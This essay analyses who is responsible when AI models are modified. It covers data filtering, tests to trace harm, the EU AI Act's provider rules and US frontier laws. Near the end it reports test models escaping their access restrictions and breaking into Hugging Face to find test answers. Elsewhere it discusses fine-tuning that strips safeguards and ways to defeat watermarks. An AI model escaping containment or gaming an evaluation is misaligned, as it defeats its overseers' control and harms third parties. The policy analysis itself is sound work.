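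Filtering looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data would keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), using a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

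O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of specialist text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Further training on ordinary text, which B might do innocently, didn't bring the knowledge back either.

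But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, and they did well on the questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second safeguard helped by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful topics, but every defence failed when an attacker combined further training with supplied information. The experiment also used test questions to measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out a laboratory project, and the models were far weaker than the best now available.

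Other results on filtering are mixed. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed weapons-related text from the training data of models at Anthropic. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to random guessing and preserved useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. They add that nobody yet knows how well it works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

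That is bad for the stranger, because the best evidence for lasting safeguards concerns biology, while the model in the example empties a bank account or crashes a hospital's network. The model may not need to know about hacking to empty the account. If D has connected it to a payment system, the ability to make legitimate transfers also lets it make mistaken ones, and A can't filter out that ability without making the product useless.

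A newer method would let A keep sensitive knowledge in its own service and leave it out of the published weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small group of neurons for each sensitive field. Training on text from that field mainly changes that group, so the developer can later delete the group and most of the knowledge with it. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had separate groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a group worked almost as well as never training on the material, and the resulting model resisted retraining meant to restore the knowledge about as well as a model that had never seen the material.

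If this works for large models, A could sell the complete version to approved customers and publish a reduced one, without paying for two training runs. A would then find it harder to argue that a safer release would have ruined its business. But Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not tried the method at frontier scale, that the experiments measured how well models predict text rather than how well they do real tasks, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

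A more basic doubt about all these methods, which Casper and colleagues raise, is that even thousands of steps of further training may cost an attacker very little. Obtaining suitable training data may be harder, but it isn't clear how much harder.

### Telling A's contribution from B's

The timeline shows what each company could have done, but not whose work caused the failure. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a copy of the base model so that an investigator can try to reproduce the harmful output and trace it to the original model or to later changes. In the example, the investigator would run A's and B's models in the same copy of D's product, with a simulated payment system, and give both models the inputs that preceded the loss.

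Suppose each model gets 1,000 attempts, and A's makes the unauthorised transfer 10 times while B's makes it 80 times. A's model can account for at most about 10 of those 80 failures, so at least 70 of them, or 87.5 per cent, would not have happened without B's changes. That easily meets a civil court's usual standard of "more likely than not". If A's model had failed 60 times, the minimum would be 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent, and the comparison would not show that B's changes probably caused this particular loss. If both models had failed equally often, suspicion would shift to A's weights and D's product.

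The investigator needs many attempts because a model's output is partly random. If A's model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 will contain no failures about nine times out of ten, and A will look better than it should. The comparison also works only if H and D logged the inputs and settings. H may have compressed the weights to save money, which can affect safety, so the investigator should test the compressed version too.

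Hacker and Holweg describe any output as the joint product of the developer and whoever customises the model, so the failures each party could prevent can overlap. Suppose B's model fails 80 times with D's instructions but only 10 times with neutral ones, and A's model also fails 10 times with D's instructions. Removing either B's changes or D's instructions would prevent 70 failures. Adding the two contributions gives 140, although only 80 failures occurred. Both companies are but-for causes of most of the harm, and a judge couldn't work out from the experiment how to divide the damages between them.

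The comparison can also be unfair to B. Hacker and Holweg think that if the base model behaves well under standard tests, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation or the way the model was used. That conclusion is premature if the base model already had the dangerous ability but did not display it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, and that further training can quickly revive the capabilities the wrapper hides.

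Suppose A's model can break into a hospital network but refuses to, and B unintentionally weakens the refusal by training the model on harmless medical records. In the test, A's model fails 0 times and B's fails 80, although B taught it nothing about hacking. The investigator could also test a third model, made by giving A's model a similar amount of training on unrelated, harmless material. If that model also attacks the network, the failures are largely due to A's fragile safeguards, and B's particular choice of data matters less.

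Finding the cause of a failure is even harder if several companies modified the model in turn. The investigator then needs every intermediate version, and some companies may have deleted theirs. Even with a full set, a jump in failures after the last change doesn't prove that the last company is solely to blame, because its change might have been harmless without an earlier one. Developers also sometimes merge models, which leaves no single earlier version to compare. Hacker and Holweg's advice to test at each stage would help. A would record how the base model performs on general tests, and B would record how its version performs in the setting it is meant for.

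### Tracing a model's ancestry

An investigator can make these comparisons only if they know that B started from A's weights, and B may not have told anyone. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of the weights close to their original values, so a fine-tuned model tends to resemble its parent much more than it resembles a separately trained model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

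A can make this easier by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies its model. Some watermarks work only while the model is generating text, and a user can switch them off. Others are part of the weights and harder to remove, though developers still struggle to make them both robust and inconspicuous. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat watermarks and ancestry tests with some effort, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

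Ancestry tests that compare weights also require access to the weights. If B offers its model only through an API, the stranger may need a court order to get them. If B trained a new model to imitate the outputs of A's model, the two may have no weights in common, so the comparison could miss the connection.

A family tree doesn't show what B did to the model. Casper and colleagues point to proof-of-training methods, which aim to verify that a model's training process had particular properties. B might use one to support its claim that it trained only on medical records. Licence terms are easier to lose track of than ancestry. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload modified versions to repositories don't reliably carry over the original model's restrictions on use. H could therefore download B's version from R without seeing A's conditions.

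## Whom does the EU AI Act hold responsible for a modified model?

Comparing A's weights with B's helps an investigator after harm has occurred, but most duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, apply before then. B therefore needs to know when it uploads its version whether the Act treats it as the maker of a model or as a user of A's.

The Act puts its main duties on the "provider" and regulates models and systems separately. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface. A can therefore be the provider of a model while D is the provider of a system built on it. Provider status determines who must document, test and report. Compensation for the stranger is a separate matter, governed partly by EU product liability law.

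### Who is the provider of a model?

The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free, so A can't avoid the role just by giving its weights away. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and uploads the result may fall outside the definition.

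The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) and the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, whose failures could do widespread harm.

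If A pays a contractor to train a model and then releases it, A is the provider. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. A developer that uploads its model to R remains the provider, so R doesn't become the provider by storing the files. H is probably not the provider of B's model either, because it neither developed nor commissioned the model.

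The answer can change if A excludes use of its model in the EU. Suppose A supplies the model to D outside the EU, and D builds it into a product that it sells inside the EU. A is normally still the provider, because the Commission treats the model as reaching the market inside D's product. But if A has clearly and unequivocally excluded EU use, D becomes the provider of the model. The Commission wants some company to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU. As the provider, D would have to provide a summary of training data that it never saw. Many open-weight developers keep that data private, so D might be unable to comply and would do better to choose another model.

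Publishing the weights can reduce A's duties. If the model has no systemic risk and a free and open-source licence, A doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. Under the Commission's fairly narrow reading of this exemption, a licence doesn't qualify if it makes very large users get separate permission, which seems to rule out Meta's licence for Llama. A licence can include proportionate restrictions for safety reasons.

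Hacker and Holweg would extend provider status to companies that put their own name on somebody else's model, because they lend it their reputation. In their example, a firm becomes a provider if it calls its assistant "PromptCompany-GPT" but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT". The idea is appealing in the case of Composer 2, because customers at first saw only Cursor's name. But the Act's definition requires a provider to have developed or commissioned the model, so a new label alone is probably not enough.

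### Later training by the provider or an outsider

Suppose A keeps improving its model for a year after release. The European Commission treats every version as the same model, from the start of the large pretraining run through all later development by A or on A's behalf. Developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their models, so it would be hard to say where one model ended and the next began. A must keep its documentation up to date throughout and, if the model carries systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk.

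If B independently carries out the same training that A used for an update, B may have created a new model. A already owes duties for its model, and counting its updates as part of that model keeps those duties in place. B's case is different because A may not know that B exists.

It can be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. The Commission says an important factor may be who controls the weights. If A keeps the weights on its own computers and lets B train them there, the result may count as A's own modification, and A would remain responsible for it. If B downloads the weights and trains them itself, B is clearly the modifier. This is one of the few points where the guidelines directly address control. Treating the hosted case differently makes sense because A keeps control of B's version.

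### The one-third rule

In principle, B becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

For example, if training A's model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B becomes a provider when its modification uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fine-tune of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP uses 0.01 per cent of the original compute and would have to be more than 3,300 times larger to reach the threshold.

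The Commission uses a fraction because the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a bigger model. When B trains A's model, the number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out. B therefore becomes a provider, approximately, if it trains on more than a third as much data as A did. If A used 30 trillion tokens, B would need more than 10 trillion, while the small fine-tune would correspond to about 3 billion. The approximation is worse for reinforcement learning, where a model may make many attempts at one task and the computing depends less on the amount of data.

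B may not know how much computing A used. If B can't be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the model's category:

| Original model | Computing used by A | B's threshold if it knows A's figure | B's threshold if it can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

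The substitute is normally stricter, because A's model must usually have exceeded the threshold for its category to be in that category. In the second row, B's threshold falls by a factor of 90 because A has kept a number secret. B has a good reason to ask for that number, but A has less reason to provide it.

In 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would meet the criterion, and described it as mainly forward-looking. Composer 2 may already meet it. Lee Robinson estimated that a quarter of the computing went into the base model. If he is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, or about nine times the threshold. If Robinson counted computing in the same way as the Commission, and Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 and Moonshot is responsible only for Kimi.

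A new provider's ordinary duties cover only the modification. B would document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. But if A's model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too, and B must notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists other duties for such models, including adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The guidelines don't expressly limit these duties to B's changes, and such a limit would be hard to apply when the danger comes from combining those changes with A's model.

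### Is computing power a good measure?

Training compute is a poor measure of control, because B has complete control over its copy once it downloads the weights, before it does any training.

The threshold is also a weak measure of added risk, since even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology missing from their filtered models with only about 0.05 per cent as much text as in the original training. Even if that had turned a harmless model into a dangerous one, the modification would have been about 600 times too small to meet the threshold. Conversely, a company that trained A's model on more than 10 trillion tokens of ordinary Portuguese could become a provider without making the model any more dangerous.

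Several modifications can together exceed a third of the original training even if none does alone. If three companies in turn each add a quarter, the total is three quarters.

One answer is that A should anticipate what small fine-tunes will do. The European Commission justifies B's duties above the threshold partly by arguing that A can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that A should foresee much of what happens below the threshold, including the cheap removal of safeguards, which A can simulate before release. That division of labour seems sensible for the most capable models. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that, for coding models, it is more efficient for one developer to act at the source than for a thousand companies to act downstream.

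But this answer fails for models without systemic risk, because their providers have no general duty to assess dangers. Suppose A trained its model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and B uses a small fine-tune to make it much better at fraud. The rules for models would not require either company to assess that danger.

The case for a simple threshold is mostly practical. B can calculate before training whether it will cross the threshold, and two companies in the same position will get the same answer. The Commission can enforce the rule without first arguing about what "significant" means. It also defends the high threshold as letting the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive paperwork. Computing power is also some indication of resources, since a company that can afford 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training can afford to test the result. Hacker and Holweg agree that FLOP thresholds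 are crude, but point out that benchmark scores and model size are too. They also expect companies to arrange their work to avoid becoming providers. With a numerical threshold, some will presumably stop just below it, at 33 per cent.

### Adding a review of consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a computing threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a review of whether the modification creates a new risk or makes an existing one worse. They argue that the Act must cover some fine-tuners, using the example of an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If the Act covered only original developers, they say, nobody would have to evaluate the added danger, because the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning and a hateful chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act. The one-third rule leaves almost the same gap, because a collection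 of hate speech will be tiny compared with the pretraining data.

They also recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. If B trained A's model on medical records, its list should include the loss of A's safeguards against hacking. That failure would be severe and fairly plausible, and B could easily miss it unless it repeated A's tests. A fine-tune of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP might then count as substantial despite its small size. Hacker and Holweg would scale the duties with the extent of the modification and with the severity and likelihood of the harm, and simplify the procedures for smaller companies.

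This would catch many of the cases that the one-third rule misses, but B would have to do some of a provider's work to find out whether it counted as a provider. A careless company would also find fewer risks than a careful one, and might therefore escape further duties. A regulator could check the review later, but almost any risk looks obvious after an accident.

A narrower addition would count the deliberate removal of safeguards as a significant modification, however little computing it takes. B would know whether it had done this. The Commission could probably make the change without new legislation, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test already mentions systemic risk. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers specifically when they exceed a third, so it should announce any exception before enforcing it. The addition would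 not cover accidental damage to safeguards.

EU legislators recently wrote a rule that depends on consequences. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.

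The result must be achievable without "significant technical modification". A provider therefore has to prevent easy misuse, but probably not misuse by an expert who first retrains the model. If people get round the safeguards, the correction expected by law depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. This test doesn't use FLOP, which shows that the EU doesn't have to rely on computing power alone. But such a rule is easier to write for one well-defined harm than for systemic risk in general.

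### When the purpose changes

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list covering areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under Article 25, another company can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways, none of which depends on computing power: it can put its own name on one, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

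A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) didn't foresee it, and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. So for high-risk systems, the Act's test already depends on a modification's consequences. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers how this might work in practice. The think tank CERRE published the paper, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

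In one of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool that sends a general-purpose system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although nobody has altered the model. In another example, a retailer changes the scoring weights of a recruitment system through the vendor's settings menu. This change may affect the risk to applicants, but it is less clear whether it counts as a substantial modification.

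It is also unclear how much use in a high-risk area makes a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes one as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the results. Schnurr is less certain about employees who rank candidates by hand but use an assistant to summarise or compare CVs. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 may help. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system that points a person to relevant data may be doing only preparatory work under the guidelines, while one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role.

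The draft also makes sales material more important. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. The system is then already high-risk, and a customer who uses it for recruitment hasn't changed its purpose. But if the provider's documents clearly exclude recruitment, a customer who uses the system for it anyway becomes the new provider and takes on responsibility for the system.

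D's payment assistant is probably not high-risk. If a bank bought it and used it to score borrowers, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system, even though A's and B's weights would be unchanged. Responsibility is much harder to determine if nobody decides to use the assistant that way. Suppose the bank only tells it to reduce losses, and it starts scoring borrowers without being told to. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that somebody deliberately changed the purpose.

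Article 25 is also hard to apply to systems that depend on each other. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses the estimate to decide when to alert staff that a patient is getting worse. A planned update improves the first system's estimates but makes the second system's alerts less reliable, although nobody has changed the second system. Perhaps neither has undergone a substantial modification. Schnurr also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges this would add to the cost of compliance.

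### What the original provider still owes

When Article 25 makes another company the provider, the original provider loses that role for the specific system but must help its successor. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing, where these are relevant to the successor's obligations. Regulators will be able to fine companies that don't comply. This should help more warnings reach companies further down the chain.

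The duty has a large exception. An original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This makes the duty easy to avoid, and it means the successor may get the least information when it uses the system in a way the original provider thought unsuitable.

Under a separate rule, a company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If D's product were high-risk, A would apparently need a written agreement with D, even though A only published its weights and may never have heard of D. The Omnibus doesn't explain how A would do this. It also doesn't specify whether a supplier that forbids high-risk use is free of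 the duty, a question Schnurr had raised before the final text appeared.

### What applies in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but Article 25 does not. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

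The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators cited late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. With some exceptions, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The owner of an old system may therefore prefer to leave it alone, even if an update would make it safer.

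The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities ordinarily supervise AI systems. The Commission's AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, so it can examine most of a closed chain at once. In the example, A would answer to the Commission and D to a national authority, and each authority might see only part of what went wrong.

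Companies are also still waiting for guidance on Article 25. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). The Commission's list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes separate guidance on substantial modification. In June 2026 Schnurr still described the guidance as forthcoming, and no draft or final version of the value-chain guidelines appears to have come out by 5 December. The Act requires the Commission to issue them, but the Omnibus sets no deadline. Until then, A and D can only guess how much technical access is reasonable and what an agreement between a publisher of weights and an unknown customer should contain.

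## Whom do American frontier AI laws hold responsible?

American legislators have mostly put safety duties on the company that trained a model, and left out the companies that store it, host it or build products on it. The laws also cover fewer models than the EU's AI Act does. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois are all 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If a model was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider therefore has heavy duties in Europe, but no company counts as its "frontier developer" in California. In the American examples, A used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

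### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training, implement shutdown capabilities, assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits.

The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, if B fine-tuned A's covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, B would have created a new covered model and owed a developer's duties for it. Below that figure, B's version would legally have been a derivative of A's model, and A would have had to consider the dangers of derivatives as well as those of the original.

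This threshold was a fixed amount, unlike the EU's one-third rule. If B uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune A's model, SB 1047 would have made B a developer, but B would be well short of the EU's threshold, which in this case is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference grows with the compute used to train the base model. If A had used 10²⁷ FLOP, the EU's threshold would be about eleven times SB 1047's. The EU's fraction is a better measure of B's share of the work, but a fixed amount is a better sign of whether B can afford serious testing, since only B's own compute counts toward it.

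The shutdown duty required a developer to be able to stop its training run and the copies and derivatives it controlled. After publication, that meant only the copies on A's own computers, so A could have complied fully while H went on running B's version. The legislature sensibly avoided requiring A to do the impossible, but this limit applied only to shutdown. Before release, A would still have had to take care that derivatives would not cause a catastrophe.

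### Who is a frontier developer?

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and in September 2025 he signed a replacement, SB 53. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 calls it "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool. In March 2026, New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to use nearly the same definitions as SB 53, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, described in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), takes effect on the same day. The Illinois law goes further by requiring third-party audits, but only from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

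The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If A pays a contractor to train such a model, A is a frontier developer because it initiated the training. The contractor may be one too, because it did the training.

Any frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

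A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments and explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Only large developers face the main penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. If A's revenue was $400 million, it has duties under SB 53 but cannot be fined under that law for breaching them.

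### Whose computing counts?

Both laws count the computing used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If A trains its model in stages, it must add together the computing used in each stage. It is less clear whether B must add A's computing to its own.

| A's computing | B's computing | If B counts only its own | If B must add A's |
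|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Only A is a frontier developer | A and B both are |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Neither is | Only B is |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Only B is | Only B is |

The first row is a strong argument against making B add A's computing to its own. Every start-up that made a small change to A's model would become a frontier developer, although the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The definition of a frontier developer also refers to computing that "the person has used", which most naturally means B's own.

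Lawyers have been more cautious. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the compute count as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, without separating A's work from B's. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that substantially modify large models to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority. This is prudent for a company near the threshold, but it doesn't show that SB 53 covers a small fine-tuner.

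The drawback of counting only B's own computing is that a frontier model can have no frontier developer, as in the second row. B's version took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, enough to make it a frontier model, but neither company did enough of the training to qualify. Under the EU's rules, A would still be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

Regulators could fix this more easily in New York, where the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. If a rule made B add A's computing to its own and A kept its figure secret, B would struggle to tell whether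 the law applied, and outsiders would struggle to check.

### Publishing weights is deployment

SB 53 and RAISE define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights qualifies, so A must publish its transparency report by the time it uploads the files. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

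B, R, H and D might all count as deploying the model in this sense, but only frontier developers must report. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, deploys, licenses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. So in the example, A has all the duties. B has none unless its own training was enormous, and R, H and D have none for storing, running or using the model.

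The result is less certain if H is a cloud company that has also trained its own frontier model. The reporting rule applies whenever a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, and it isn't expressly limited to the developer's own models. On a literal reading, H would have to publish a report before hosting A's model, while a competitor that had never trained a model would not. Legislators probably didn't intend this.

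The laws are also vague about A's duties once other companies change its model. A must report critical incidents involving "its frontier models", but B's version may no longer be one of A's. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she issued a memo about amendments she had agreed with the legislature. According to the memo as reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated company had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge. That suggests A might sometimes have to report on B's version.

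The final amendments, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contain no such sentence, but they allow a large developer to argue that somebody else is responsible for the harm. A's duty begins only when it discovers an incident or, in New York, learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer that pays no attention to what others do with its weights will have less to report.

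One category of incident is an unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. This describes a thief's changes better than B's. If A's licence allows any modification, B's work was authorised even if B removed every safeguard. If A's licence forbids removing safeguards, A might have to report the change once somebody is killed or injured.

When New York rewrote its act, it also removed a rule that suited open-weight models fairly well. The version that the New York State Senate first passed required a large developer to explain how its testing assessed whether someone could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that made critical harm more likely. A developer would have had to do something like the worst-case testing that OpenAI did voluntarily for gpt-oss. The original act also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which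 means training one model on the outputs of another, if the company spent at least $5 million on it.

The present laws may lead to the same testing indirectly. A large developer's framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which includes foreseeable risk from deployment, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. A framework that ignored how easily safeguards can be removed would therefore be hard to defend. But A writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, so it may find a weak commitment easier to keep than a strong one.

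Most accidents like the stranger's would be too small for these rules. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks and thefts that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Emptying one bank account would fall far below those thresholds. The hospital's network crash might qualify if it seriously injured more than 50 patients. If the crash was caused by a loss of control over the model, fewer injuries would be enough to make it a reportable incident. The stranger can't sue A for violating RAISE because the law expressly creates no private right to sue, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

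### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* explains that OpenAI had relaxed the models' normal restrictions for an internal test of their hacking ability. The models exploited an unknown flaw in software meant to limit their access, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models.

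Responsibility for preventing this breach was unusually easy to assign. OpenAI trained the models, ran them and designed the test, so it had control at every stage. Hugging Face was the victim, not a distributor of the models. If someone had instead downloaded an open-weight model, retrained it for hacking and run the same test on a rented computer, at least three companies might have been able to prevent the breach.

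Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the breach as a reason to pass it. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so they had not written it in response.

### A duty to be able to shut a model down

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that operates an AI system, or a larger system that incorporates it, and offers it to others through an API, hosted service or similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. The AI system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices.

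Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down completely. After finding that a serious incident had occurred, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

This approach is nearly the reverse of SB 53's. A company's duties would depend on whether it runs the system and earns money from it, not on who did the training. The bill could cover H for hosting B's version, and D for operating a product that incorporates it, if either earned enough. The computing threshold applies to the whole system, so A's training would presumably count even though H and D did none of it. The bill wouldn't cover R or B if they only distributed files, or A if it published its weights and offered no service.

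The revenue condition could exempt a widely used open-weight model. Suppose 20 hosts each earn $100 million a year from A's model. Together they earn $2 billion, but none reaches $500 million, so the Secretary could not order any of them to stop. A closed model with the same sales would be covered because one company would receive all the revenue.

Suppose A also earns $600 million by selling access to its own model. The bill then covers A, which must be able to "shut down such technology". If that phrase includes copies on other people's computers, A can't comply, and the bill would effectively forbid successful API companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. If it means only the service that A runs, A can easily comply, but shutting down that service won't stop H.

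The second reading seems more natural because the other required powers, such as suspending accounts, make sense only for a service that a company operates. In an August interview, Lieu also said the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But SB 1047 expressly limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, and the Kill Switch Act contains no such wording. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available, so regulations might clarify this either way.

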